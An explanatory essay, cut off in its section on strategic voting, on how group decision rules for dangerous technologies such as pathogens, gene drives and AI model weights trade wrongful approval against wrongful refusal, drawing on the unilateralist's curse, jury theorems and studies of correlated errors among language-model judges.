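# Unanimity, majority or delegation: how decision rules for dangerous technologies trade deadlock against unilateral action

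## What can go wrong when a group controls a dangerous technology?

A decision rule is a procedure for turning the judgements of a group's members into a single decision. When the group controls a dangerous technology, the rule governs access decisions, which determine whether anyone may build, share, publish or use the technology, or a material or piece of knowledge that makes it possible. Such decisions arise in different fields. Each of the few governments thought to have understood the hydrogen bomb before the late 1970s had to decide whether to reveal how it worked, according to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Biologists who can make a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, must decide whether to release the altered organism into the wild. A company that has trained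 a capable AI model must decide whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that let other people run and modify a copy.

Requiring many members of a group to consent makes it harder for one mistaken or reckless member to cause a disaster, but easier for one member to block something that would have done good.

### Five laboratories and four rules

Suppose five laboratories can each make a dangerous pathogen. Research on it might yield a vaccine against a disease that kills many people, but the pathogen might also escape, or the method might help someone build a weapon. Nobody can be sure beforehand whether the work would do more good than harm. Each laboratory weighs the evidence honestly and reaches its own view, and some of those views may be wrong.

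The five laboratories have to decide how many of them must consent before any of them starts. This number is the threshold, k out of n members. A threshold of one lets each laboratory start on its own judgement. Three is a majority, meaning more than half the members, four is a supermajority, meaning more than a bare majority but fewer than all, and five is unanimity. Diplomats usually practise unanimity as consensus, under which a proposal passes if no member formally objects. The laboratories could instead delegate the decision to one person, such as the head of one of the laboratories, or to a small body.

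The group can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful approval is going ahead with something that does more harm than good; wrongful refusal is failing to go ahead with something that does more good than harm. "Wrongful" describes the result and implies no blame, since a laboratory can reason carefully from the evidence it has and still be wrong. If four laboratories judge correctly and one does not, the outcome depends on the rule:

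| Rule | The work is harmful, and one laboratory wrongly favours it | The work is worthwhile, and one laboratory wrongly opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | Wrongful approval | Work goes ahead |
| Three must agree | Work does not start | Work goes ahead |
| All five must agree | Work does not start | Wrongful refusal |
| A director decides | Wrongful approval only if the director comes from the mistaken laboratory | Wrongful refusal only if the director comes from the mistaken laboratory |

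Majority rule does well here because only one laboratory is wrong. If three of them had relied on the same misleading animal experiment and come to favour a harmful project, a majority would have approved it, but a unanimity requirement would have stopped it. Majority voting performs well in Bostrom and colleagues' model, but they expect it to reduce the group's bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent. The best threshold depends on how likely it is that one, two or three laboratories are wrong at the same time.

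If any laboratory can act alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everybody. The more laboratories there are, the likelier it becomes that at least one badly overestimates the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse: well-meaning actors take a harmful step too often, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Under unanimity, the most pessimistic laboratory decides, so beneficial steps are taken too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat this reversed case as formally equivalent, and one of their examples is a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it.

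Delegation differs from a threshold of one, where any member may act alone, although a single judgement is enough in both cases. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock warned against confusing the two in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, using road repair as an example. If any resident may order repairs at public expense, everybody orders too many. Giving one commissioner exclusive power over repairs costs the average taxpayer less, even one who disagrees with the commissioner's choices. Similarly, leaving the pathogen decision to one director creates one chance of a mistaken "yes", while letting five laboratories act freely creates five. The drawback, which they describe in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, is that everyone else must live with what that person chooses.

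Deadlock occurs when a group cannot reach a decision because it cannot meet the required threshold. This can be a good outcome. If the pathogen work would have done more harm than good, the laboratory that held out against four others prevented that harm. Deadlock can also come from bargaining rather than an honest difference of judgement. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that under unanimity the others need every member's consent, so each member can demand a lot in return for it. A laboratory might think the vaccine project excellent and still refuse until the other four promise it the patent. If only three votes were needed, the others could approve the project without it. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected the time and effort needed to reach agreement to rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity, while the harm that members suffer from one another's decisions falls.

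### Acting alone, with and without permission

Unilateral action occurs when one member acts on its own judgement. A threshold of one permits this, but under a threshold of three, a laboratory that loses the vote and starts work anyway breaks the rule. A laboratory could also withdraw from the agreement before starting. It would then break no rule that still binds it, but the pathogen would be just as dangerous.

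One hypothetical case from Bostrom and colleagues shows how easily an observer can confuse permitted unilateral action with breaking an agreement. A team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne variant of the virus. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. If the team had never agreed how to decide, the scientist was as free to do this as anyone else on the team. If they had agreed to vote, the scientist broke the agreement. The leak is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A higher approval threshold prevents permitted unilateral action, because a laboratory that follows the agreement then needs others to approve. It does not by itself restrain a laboratory that is willing to defy the group or leave it, and whether such a laboratory has reason to comply is a separate problem.

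A member who intends to defy the result also distorts the vote. In another case from Bostrom and colleagues, five nations can each carry out a project to alter the climate. Four promise to respect a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. The fifth nation can therefore help decide what the others do without being bound itself. Bostrom and colleagues see an argument for excluding it from the vote, both for fairness and as an incentive to comply.

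### Why the default matters as much as the threshold

The default is what applies if the group reaches no decision. Either the technology stays closed, or each member stays free to act. We can't tell much about how cautious a group will be from its voting threshold unless we also know the default.

If the pathogen work is banned and all five laboratories must agree to lift the ban, one laboratory can keep the ban in place against the wishes of the other four. If the work is allowed and all five must agree to restrict it, any laboratory can block the restriction and start work, even if the other four are worried. Both are unanimity rules, but in practice the second gives each laboratory the same freedom it would have if permission required only one laboratory's vote.

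International trade law went through such a reversal without giving up unanimity. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization, settling a dispute required consensus, so a country that lost a case could hold up the result by objecting. *WTO and Democracy*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen, explains that the WTO's founding rules made a tribunal's ruling binding unless all members agree to reject it. Under these rules, the losing country can block a ruling only if every other member, including the winner, joins its objection.

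Supermajority rules also favour the default, though less strongly. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, give an example with five voters and a two-thirds requirement, so a change needs four votes. The existing arrangement survives if three voters want a change and two do not, and it also survives if every voter's preference is reversed. Critics of such rules object that the status quo can win with fewer supporters than any alternative would need.

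A group that does nothing can still impose something on people, as the political scientist Douglas Rae argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He held that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable, and quoted an earlier remark by Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that government inaction is as much a choice of policy as action. If the five laboratories deadlock over a restriction, four of them live with a danger they did not accept. If they deadlock over permission, patients who might have had a vaccine go without one. Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity fully protects each member depends on the requirement covering all decisions, private as well as public. A laboratory would then need everyone's approval to start work, which means the default would have to be closed.

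The relation between passing and blocking is exact. If a measure needs k consents out of n, it fails as soon as no more than k − 1 members consent. The remaining members then number at least n − (k − 1), so any n − k + 1 members can block the measure by withholding consent. In voting theory this is an instance of a general construction. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The Topology of Simple Games*, define a simple game as a list of the coalitions that can carry a proposal against the status quo, with the condition that adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Every such game has a dual, in which a coalition wins if the members outside it could not have carried the proposal in the original game. For five laboratories with one vote each, the numbers are these:

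| Consents needed to pass | Members needed to block | Ways the other four can vote that make one laboratory's vote pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 of 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 of 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 of 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 of 16 |

A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others have voted. A laboratory's vote is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other four consent, which is why the last column is the same in either direction. The game theorists Dubey and Shapley found that this symmetry holds between any simple game and its dual. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) also includes this result. Under a threshold of one, a laboratory's consent is pivotal when all the others have refused, while under unanimity it is pivotal when all the others have agreed. The counts are not probabilities, because laboratories that read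 the same evidence will tend to vote alike.

The duality also means that people can describe one rule in two ways. Valentiner and Volić observe that an American jury can be seen as needing every member if the proposal is "guilty", or just one if the proposal is "innocent". The two thresholds are equal only in the middle row of the table, where three laboratories can pass a permission and three can pass a ban. If all five vote, one side must reach three, so the default never applies. It can apply if one laboratory abstains, since a two-two split leaves both proposals short.

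A resolution in the United Nations Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, so seven members can block one without any veto. In December 2014 a draft resolution on Palestine failed with eight votes in favour, two against and five abstentions. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*, note that the "no" vote of the United States did not count as a veto, because the draft would have fallen short without it. The five abstentions helped to block the draft just as the two "no" votes did, whereas under consensus the abstentions would not have blocked it.

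### Why dangerous technologies are a hard case

Most of this reasoning applies equally to a club choosing a venue or a town deciding on its roads. Decisions about a dangerous pathogen are harder, first because the harm falls on people outside the group. In Buchanan's theory the whole political community must agree, so, as Munger and Vanberg note, there are no third parties left to suffer. But five laboratories can each conclude that the risk is worth taking, agree unanimously to proceed, and start a pandemic among people who had no vote.

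Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors able to carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They see a moral case for letting those millions vote. They also note that a vote limited to capable actors could leave out sceptics, since some laboratories may be unable to make a dangerous pathogen precisely because they thought it a bad idea years ago and never developed the skill. But capable actors are much easier to identify than everyone affected, and wide consultation can be dangerous when the decision concerns knowledge, because explaining to enough people why a method is dangerous may require describing it.

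Wrongful approval may also be irreversible, because no later vote can undo a pathogen's escape. The laboratories can reconsider a wrongful refusal the next year, although people may die for want of the vaccine in the meantime. Repeated voting therefore favours release. Sievers and Daws point out that the Security Council's rules place no limit on bringing back a failed draft, and a group of laboratories with similar rules could face the same proposal every year. If each vote carried an independent one-in-twenty chance of wrongful approval, ten votes would carry about a 40 per cent chance of at least one, so a threshold that looks safe for a single decision may be too low for a series.

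Finally, some members can act without the others' help. Each of the five laboratories can make the pathogen alone, so a refusal withholds permission but can't physically stop the work. It could if each laboratory held something the others needed, such as the only sample of the virus or the only suitable equipment. Rae described groups like this, in which consensus enforces itself because any member's defection deprives all of them of the reward. One of his examples is a cartel.

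## How many consents should be required?

If the five laboratories will abide by whatever rule they adopt, the best threshold depends on how often each rule would lead to a wrongful approval or refusal, and on how harmful each mistake would be. The error rates can be calculated using probability theory, given some assumptions about how the members judge, and they differ enormously between thresholds.

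### The most optimistic member

Bostrom and colleagues start from a group of n members who all want a project to go ahead if and only if its true value to the world is above zero. Members can't observe this value, so each estimates it with a random error, which can be positive or negative and is independent of the other members' errors. Each member favours the project if their own estimate is above zero.

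Take a harmful project with a true value of −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A member then wrongly favours the project if their error is above +1. The probability of that, p, is about 0.159. Each member judges correctly with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, all n members judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them is wrong is therefore

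1 − (1 − p)^n

If any member may act alone, the group wrongly approves whenever at least one member does. The probability of this is 15.9% for a single member, just under 50% for four and 57.8% for five. It is 96.8% for twenty, the number of countries able to cool the climate in one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples.

The largest of five such errors averages about +1.16, so the most optimistic of five members will value this project at +0.16 on average, although its true value is −1. Bidders at an auction face the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If each bidder estimates an object's value independently, the winner is likely to be someone who overestimated it and so pays too much.

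The effect weakens as the project becomes more harmful. If any of five members can act alone, the project goes ahead about 95% of the time when its true value is −0.1, 11% of the time when it is −2, and less than 1% of the time when it is −3. These values are measured in standard deviations of a member's error, so very dangerous projects can still be subject to the curse. A project that could kill millions of people counts as only mildly negative if honest estimates of its value vary even more widely than the harm.

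Now suppose the project is worthwhile, with a true value of +1, and any one member can block it. A member wrongly opposes it if their error is below −1. As before, this has probability p = 0.159, and the chance that at least one of n members makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

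### Error rates for five members

For thresholds between one and five, we need the probability that a given number of members are wrong at once. Exactly three of five are wrong with probability 10 × p³ × (1 − p)², since there are ten ways to choose the three, and the other cases work similarly. A harmful project passes a threshold of k if at least k members are wrong, while a worthwhile one fails if at least 6 − k are wrong, since that leaves fewer than k to consent.

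| Rule | Wrongful approval (true value −1) | Wrongful refusal (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One of five must consent | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of five | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All five | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| One delegate decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Requiring two consents instead of one cuts wrongful approvals by about 40 percentage points and adds less than a third of a point to wrongful refusals. Going from four consents to all five is justified only if the harm is very great, because it cuts wrongful approvals by about a quarter of a point and makes the group turn down another 40% of the worthwhile projects.

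Delegating the decision to one person avoids the curse but does worse on both counts than requiring three consents out of five. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a rule that the tallest person able to act should decide for everyone. Even this arbitrary rule greatly reduced the losses from the curse in their five-member calculations. Majority voting did better, and came close to the result someone who knew the true value would achieve.

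Voting loses information, since a member who thinks the project slightly good casts the same vote as one who thinks it wonderful. If the five members could average their estimates, the error in the average would have a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and they would be wrong 1.3% of the time instead of 3.1%. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study the same k-of-n rules as a way for organisations to choose projects. They justify using yes-or-no votes on the ground that members can't communicate or process everything they have learned.

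### Setting the threshold by the stakes

Three of five is the natural choice if the two mistakes are equally bad, but they seldom are when a pathogen is involved. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, the economists Nitzan and Paroush (1984) extended their earlier work on voting to cases where one mistake is worse than the other, and proved which rule gives the best expected result.

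Their answer follows from treating each vote as evidence. Suppose that, before anyone votes, the project is as likely to be worthwhile as harmful. A member votes "yes" with probability 0.841 if it is worthwhile and 0.159 if it is harmful, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that it is worthwhile by 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3. A "no" divides the odds by the same number. A "yes" and a "no" therefore cancel out, and the odds depend only on how many votes one side leads by. If "yes" leads by d votes, the odds that the project is worthwhile are 5.3^d to 1.

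The group should go ahead if those odds are greater than the cost of a wrongful approval divided by the cost of a wrongful refusal. Five members who are split three to two have a lead of one, which gives odds of 5.3 to 1. A four-to-one vote has a lead of three and gives about 149 to 1, and a unanimous vote gives about 4,190 to 1. These odds are also the points at which the best threshold changes:

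| Cost of a wrongful approval, compared with a wrongful refusal | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Equal, or up to 5.3 times as great | Three of five |
| 5.3 to 149 times | Four of five |
| 149 to 4,190 times | All five |
| More than 4,190 times | Never approve |

We can check one row by counting a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1 and a wrongful approval as a loss of 100, then adding the expected losses from one worthwhile and one harmful project. The total is 3.1 under three of five, 0.46 under four of five and 0.59 under unanimity. Refusing everything would give a total of 1, because the group would always reject the worthwhile project.

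In the last row of the table, the project should be rejected even if everyone on the panel votes "yes". A unanimous "yes" still leaves about one chance in 4,190 that the project is harmful, which is too high if the harm is great enough. More generally, Nitzan and Paroush say that a decision-maker should decide without consulting anyone when the stakes and the initial odds outweigh all the votes put together. No voting rule will help a group in this position, which needs better evidence or a less dangerous version of the project.

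In general, if C is the cost ratio, the threshold should be the smallest whole number k greater than

n/2 + ln C / (2 ln((1 − p)/p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If harmful proposals are more common than worthwhile ones, C must be multiplied by the ratio between them. For a group that receives nine harmful proposals for every worthwhile one, and for which a wrongful approval costs 20 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the relevant figure is 180, and all five should have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion for organisations in general: the worse the run of proposals, the more consents they should require.

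These calculations hold the members' accuracy fixed while the harm from a mistake rises. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, worse projects are easier to recognise, so accuracy should improve too. A ratio of several hundred is consistent with members being wrong 15.9% of the time only if uncertainty grows with the stakes. That seems to fit research on a new pathogen, where the worst outcome is far worse than anything the laboratories have experienced, but it is an assumption that a group choosing a threshold would have to defend.

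The cut-offs are very sensitive to accuracy. If each member is right only 60% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the project is good by 1.5, and five of them give odds of 7.6 to 1. Even unanimous approval from five such members would justify going ahead only if a wrongful approval were less than 7.6 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

Members may also be better at recognising worthwhile projects than harmful ones, or the reverse. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, extended the theory to a more general setting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, restate and prove the result for members whose accuracy differs between the two cases. For example, five laboratories might see benefits more easily than dangers, and each vote for 80% of worthwhile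 projects but also for 40% of harmful ones. A "yes" now only doubles the odds that a project is worthwhile, while a "no" divides them by three. A three-to-two vote in favour gives odds of 8 to 9, slightly against the project. These laboratories should therefore require four consents even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

All these figures assume that members vote according to their own judgment. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that this is rational under a k-of-n rule only if the threshold is already the best one.

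Members can also differ in how often they are right. Nitzan and Paroush show that a member who is right with probability a should have a vote with weight ln(a/(1 − a)). A director who is right 99% of the time would have a weight of 4.6, and four colleagues who are right 70% of the time would have 0.85 each, or 3.4 together. With equal stakes and equal initial odds, the group should follow the director even if all four colleagues disagree. If the director is right only 95% of the time, the weight falls to 2.9, and the group should follow the colleagues if all four oppose the director. This is a good mathematical case for delegating to an outstanding expert, but the group has to know who the expert is and roughly how much more accurate they are than the others.

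### Why larger groups need a lead rather than a fraction

The oldest result in this field is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, that chance falls as the group grows.

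If each member is wrong 15.9% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 6.8% of the time with three members, 3.1% with five and 0.7% with nine. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of this result, the Condorcet jury theorem. Both follow from members making independent errors. As the group grows, these errors cancel out around the median opinion, which decides a majority vote, while the most extreme opinion moves further from the truth.

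Each pair of opposed votes cancels, so the strength of the evidence depends only on the winning side's lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) warns that a panel's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to a particular vote. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split eight to six.

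A supermajority rule for access decisions should therefore require a fixed lead in votes rather than a fixed fraction. Suppose a wrongful approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, so that our members need a lead of three votes. They would then need four votes out of five, nine out of 15, or 52 out of 101. Sah and Stiglitz derived the same pattern. If members are equally prone to both mistakes, the threshold should rise by about one vote for every two members who join, so the best rule moves closer to a bare majority as the group grows. Under a two-thirds rule, the required lead grows with the group, from three votes in a group of five to five in a group of 15. A body that keeps this rule while admitting new members therefore demands, intentionally or not, increasingly strong evidence before it approves anything.

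Even so, few people would release a dangerous pathogen on a vote of 52 to 49, and they would be right to hesitate. The calculation treats the 101 opinions as independent evidence, but people's opinions are rarely independent of one another.

### When members make the same mistake

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List object to Condorcet's theorem because jurors in a courtroom, and the members of many expert panels, all see the same evidence, and their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. If it is misleading, additional jurors will be misled too. Five laboratories that have all read the same animal study are in a similar position.

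Now suppose that, in the five-member example, all the members rely on the same source one time in five and so make the same judgement, which is wrong with the usual probability of 0.159. The rest of the time they judge independently. Each member is as accurate as before.

| Consents required | Wrongful approval, independent errors | Wrongful approval, errors sometimes shared | Wrongful refusal, errors sometimes shared |
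|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 49.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 49.4% |

Unanimity lets through one harmful project in 10,000 when people's errors are independent, but about one in 31 when their errors are correlated, because no threshold can stop a project that everyone has misjudged for the same reason. Correlation makes the unilateralist's curse slightly milder, since there are fewer independent chances for somebody to be too optimistic, but it removes most of the protection that the fourth and fifth consents gave.

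Occasional shared mistakes also change the best rule. Requiring three of five consents is still best until a wrongful approval is 5.3 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Requiring four is then best until the ratio reaches about 24, and beyond that the group should never approve. Unanimity isn't the best rule at any ratio. With independent errors, a vote could justify approval at ratios up to 4,190, so occasional shared mistakes lower that limit by a factor of more than 170.

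In this example, a four-to-one vote is stronger evidence for the project than a unanimous one, because the dissenting vote shows that the members were not all relying on the same source. The odds are still 149 to 1 after a four-to-one vote but only about 16 to 1 after a five-to-nil vote. A threshold rule cannot use this difference, because if four consents are enough to approve the project, five are too.

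Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyse shared errors more generally. In their model, each member's vote depends partly on a factor common to all members and partly on one specific to that member. They prove that stronger correlation makes unanimity worse at stopping bad proposals and a threshold of one worse at passing good ones. They also prove that when the correlation is nearly perfect, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single member whatever its threshold. Finally, they find a reversal like the one above, in which unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

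In their model, there is also a limit to how accurate a majority vote can be. If each member's accuracy corresponds to z standard deviations and the members' underlying judgements have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large group deciding by majority is Φ(−z/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Our members have a z of 1. If ρ were 0.6, an infinitely large group of them would still be wrong 9.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% for one member alone.

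A correlation of 0.6 is close to what Li and Hai measured. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to questions that people often get wrong. The correct verdict on each item was known. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Asking the same model several times gave a median correlation of 1.00, so the extra votes added almost no information.

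Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to the costs of the two mistakes, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the costs. That proportion may not hold for dangerous technologies, because the costs in the experiment, adjusted for how common bad items were, differed by at most a factor of four. Shared errors weaken the protection from high thresholds most, and a group has little use for high thresholds until the costs are much more unequal.

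*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a pattern of errors much like the one in the small example. Nine language models judged about 1,000 items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, so no voting threshold could have produced the right answer on those 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item.

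Both experiments used language models, and the correlation between human experts or governments could be higher or lower. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews earlier theoretical work by Ladha (1992) and Berg (1993), who found that a majority can still outperform an individual when votes are correlated, although its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows. Ladha also showed that a majority can become more accurate if different groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even when some voters are poorly informed. For the five laboratories, replacing one member with somebody who relies on different data could therefore help more than raising the threshold from four to five.

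### What it costs to reach a decision

The analysis so far has left out the cost of voting. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each review of a project costs something, and compare a committee, in which everyone reviews every project, with a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project passes from one level to the next only if the lower level approves it, so it needs everyone's consent. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and it goes ahead as soon as any unit accepts it. A hierarchy has the same error rates as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy has the same error rates as a committee that requires one vote, but both need fewer reviews.

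With our five members, a hierarchy would review a harmful project about 1.2 times on average, because the first reviewer usually rejects it, and a worthwhile one about 3.6 times. A polyarchy would review a harmful project about 3.6 times and a worthwhile one about 1.2 times. A committee always needs five reviews. For most organisations, extra reviews only take money and time, and Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy may also cause the longest delays. When the proposal is itself a dangerous piece of knowledge, each review also adds a person who knows it. A hierarchy is safer in this respect because most harmful proposals reach only one reader, while a polyarchy keeps passing them to new reviewers until one approves.

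In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. They had ordinary economic projects in mind. A firm that backs a bad product loses its investment, and an economy in which many firms can try things gains from good ideas that others have missed. Their later reasoning about the quality of proposals implies that the conclusion should change where the harm from one bad project can far exceed the benefit from a good one.

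In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock also account for the effort of getting people to agree. They draw two curves against the number of people whose consent is required. As that number rises, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions falls, and the effort of reaching agreement grows. A person choosing a rule in advance should add the two curves and pick the number at which the total is lowest.

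The best number of consents to require depends on the kind of decision. For most public services, Buchanan and Tullock expect it to fall well short of unanimity. But if a decision could severely harm a person, the expected harm stays high until almost everyone must consent, and that person may prefer no collective decision unless the rule is close to unanimity. They give the example of towns that require nearly all the neighbours to agree before a landowner can put a plot to a new use. The same reasoning applies more strongly to decisions about a pathogen that could kill people.

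These curves and the error rates measure different things. In Buchanan and Tullock's scheme, unanimity protects each member perfectly because no one will consent to their own loss, whereas in Bostrom and colleagues' model a member can consent to a disaster by mistake. Wrongful refusals enter Buchanan and Tullock's scheme only indirectly, through what they call the opportunity costs of bargains that never take place.

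We can roughly combine the two approaches. Suppose errors are independent and a wrongful approval is 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so that unanimity is the most accurate rule. Suppose also that even when all five members privately favour the project, one of them may hold out for a better deal and cause it to fail. If the chance of this is more than about one in three, requiring four consents out of five becomes the better rule, provided nobody can then hold out successfully.

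Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that this condition is realistic. Getting four consents from a group of five is much easier than getting four from a group of four, because a member who demands too much can be replaced. They mention towns where any 20% of the property owners in an area can block a change of land use. The applicant then needs at least 80% of the owners to consent or not object, which they think is much easier than getting everyone's consent. A spare member also reduces wrongful refusals. If members err independently, a group that requires four consents out of four wrongly refuses a worthwhile project 49.9% of the time, while one that requires four out of five does so 18.1% of the time. However, wrongful approvals rise from 0.06% to 0.3%.

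Buchanan and Tullock see little reason not to let one person make all of a group's decisions if the common good is fairly easy to determine and everyone wants to promote it. They think the case for democratic procedures has to rest on conflicting interests. The jury theorem gives a reason to vote even when interests don't conflict. Five members with identical goals are wrong 3.1% of the time if they decide by majority vote and 15.9% of the time if one of them decides, as long as their errors are independent. The extra judgements are worth having in an access decision because the common good is rarely easy to determine.

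### When members want different things

If members' interests conflict, it is less clear what counts as a wrongful approval, because the same project can be good for some members and bad for others. Suppose three laboratories would each gain 3 from a project and two would each lose 6. Everyone knows this, so there are no errors of judgement. The three form a majority and approve the project, although it does more harm than good overall. Now suppose four laboratories would each gain 10 and one would lose 1. A unanimity rule lets that one laboratory block the project despite its large net benefit, unless the others compensate it. Better evidence or a larger panel would not change the votes in either case.

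Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, asked what preferences a single person would need in order to behave like a group whose members have conflicting preferences. They converted each member's preferences into probabilities of approving various projects, then combined those probabilities under a decision rule. Under unanimity, the single person values each project at roughly the lowest value any member gives it. If any one member can approve, the value is roughly the highest. For example, two members who would each independently approve a project half the time approve it 25% of the time under unanimity and 75% of the time if either can act. The group therefore seems more risk-averse than its members under unanimity, and more risk-seeking when any one member can approve.

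A threshold can correct for some conflicts of interest, particularly when all the members lean the same way. Suppose that each laboratory in the original example would gain prestige or profit from going ahead, and that this adds 0.5 to every estimate. A majority of three now approves the harmful project 17.5% of the time instead of 3.1%. Requiring four consents lowers wrongful approvals to 3.4%, with wrongful refusals at 3.9%, so the biased group with the higher threshold does almost as well as the unbiased group with a simple majority. But laboratories that all profit from approval have little reason to choose that threshold, so the people who would bear the risk may have to insist on it.

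## Do people vote differently when the rule changes?

The error rates for each threshold are based on the assumption of sincere voting, in which each laboratory consents whenever its own evidence favours the project. But a laboratory that cares about the result should also consider when its vote would change it, and that depends on the rule.

If all five laboratories must agree, one laboratory's "yes" matters only when the other four have also voted "yes". Suppose each of those four votes on independent evidence and is wrong 15.9% of the time. Their votes then give odds of about 790 to 1 that the project is worthwhile. The fifth laboratory's own unfavourable evidence reduces those odds by a factor of 5.3, to 149 to 1. It should still vote "yes" unless a wrongful approval is more than 149 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

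If one consent is enough, a laboratory's "yes" changes the outcome only when the other four have refused. In that case the odds are 149 to 1 against the project, even if the laboratory's own evidence is favourable, so it should withhold consent. If three consents are needed, its vote changes the outcome only when the others are split two against two. Their votes then cancel out, and the laboratory can follow its own evidence.

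Strategic voting means voting for whatever would be best if your vote decided the outcome. Even members who all want the same thing have reason to do it, and it needn't involve selfishness or deceit.

### How unanimity can convict the innocent

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built a model in which strategic voting undermines a common argument for unanimous juries, that they protect innocent defendants even though they let more guilty ones go free. The jurors share the same goals and agree on how bad each mistake is. Each receives one private piece of evidence, which is right with a known probability, and they all vote at once without talking. The jury acquits unless every juror votes guilty.

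A juror whose evidence points to innocence would vote "guilty" if the others were voting sincerely, for the reason given above. But if all such jurors did this, nobody could learn anything from a "guilty" vote, and each juror should rely on their own evidence again. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour, jurors with evidence of guilt always vote "guilty" and jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes do.

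The same calculation works for the five laboratories, with approval in place of conviction. With p and C again standing for a member's chance of error and the cost ratio, let s be the probability that a member with unfavourable evidence votes "yes" anyway. Such a member is indifferent between the two votes when

[(1 − p + ps) / (p + (1 − p)s)]^(n − 1) × p/(1 − p) = C

The fraction in square brackets shows how much more likely another member is to vote "yes" for a worthwhile project than for a harmful one. With five members, p = 0.159 and equal costs, s is about 0.54, so a laboratory with unfavourable evidence consents slightly more than half the time. By symmetry, when one consent is enough, a laboratory with favourable evidence should hold back about 54% of the time.

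| Consents required | Wrongful approval, sincere | Wrongful approval, strategic | Wrongful refusal, sincere | Wrongful refusal, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 57.8% | 31.7% | 0.01% | 8.5% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five | 0.01% | 8.5% | 57.8% | 31.7% |

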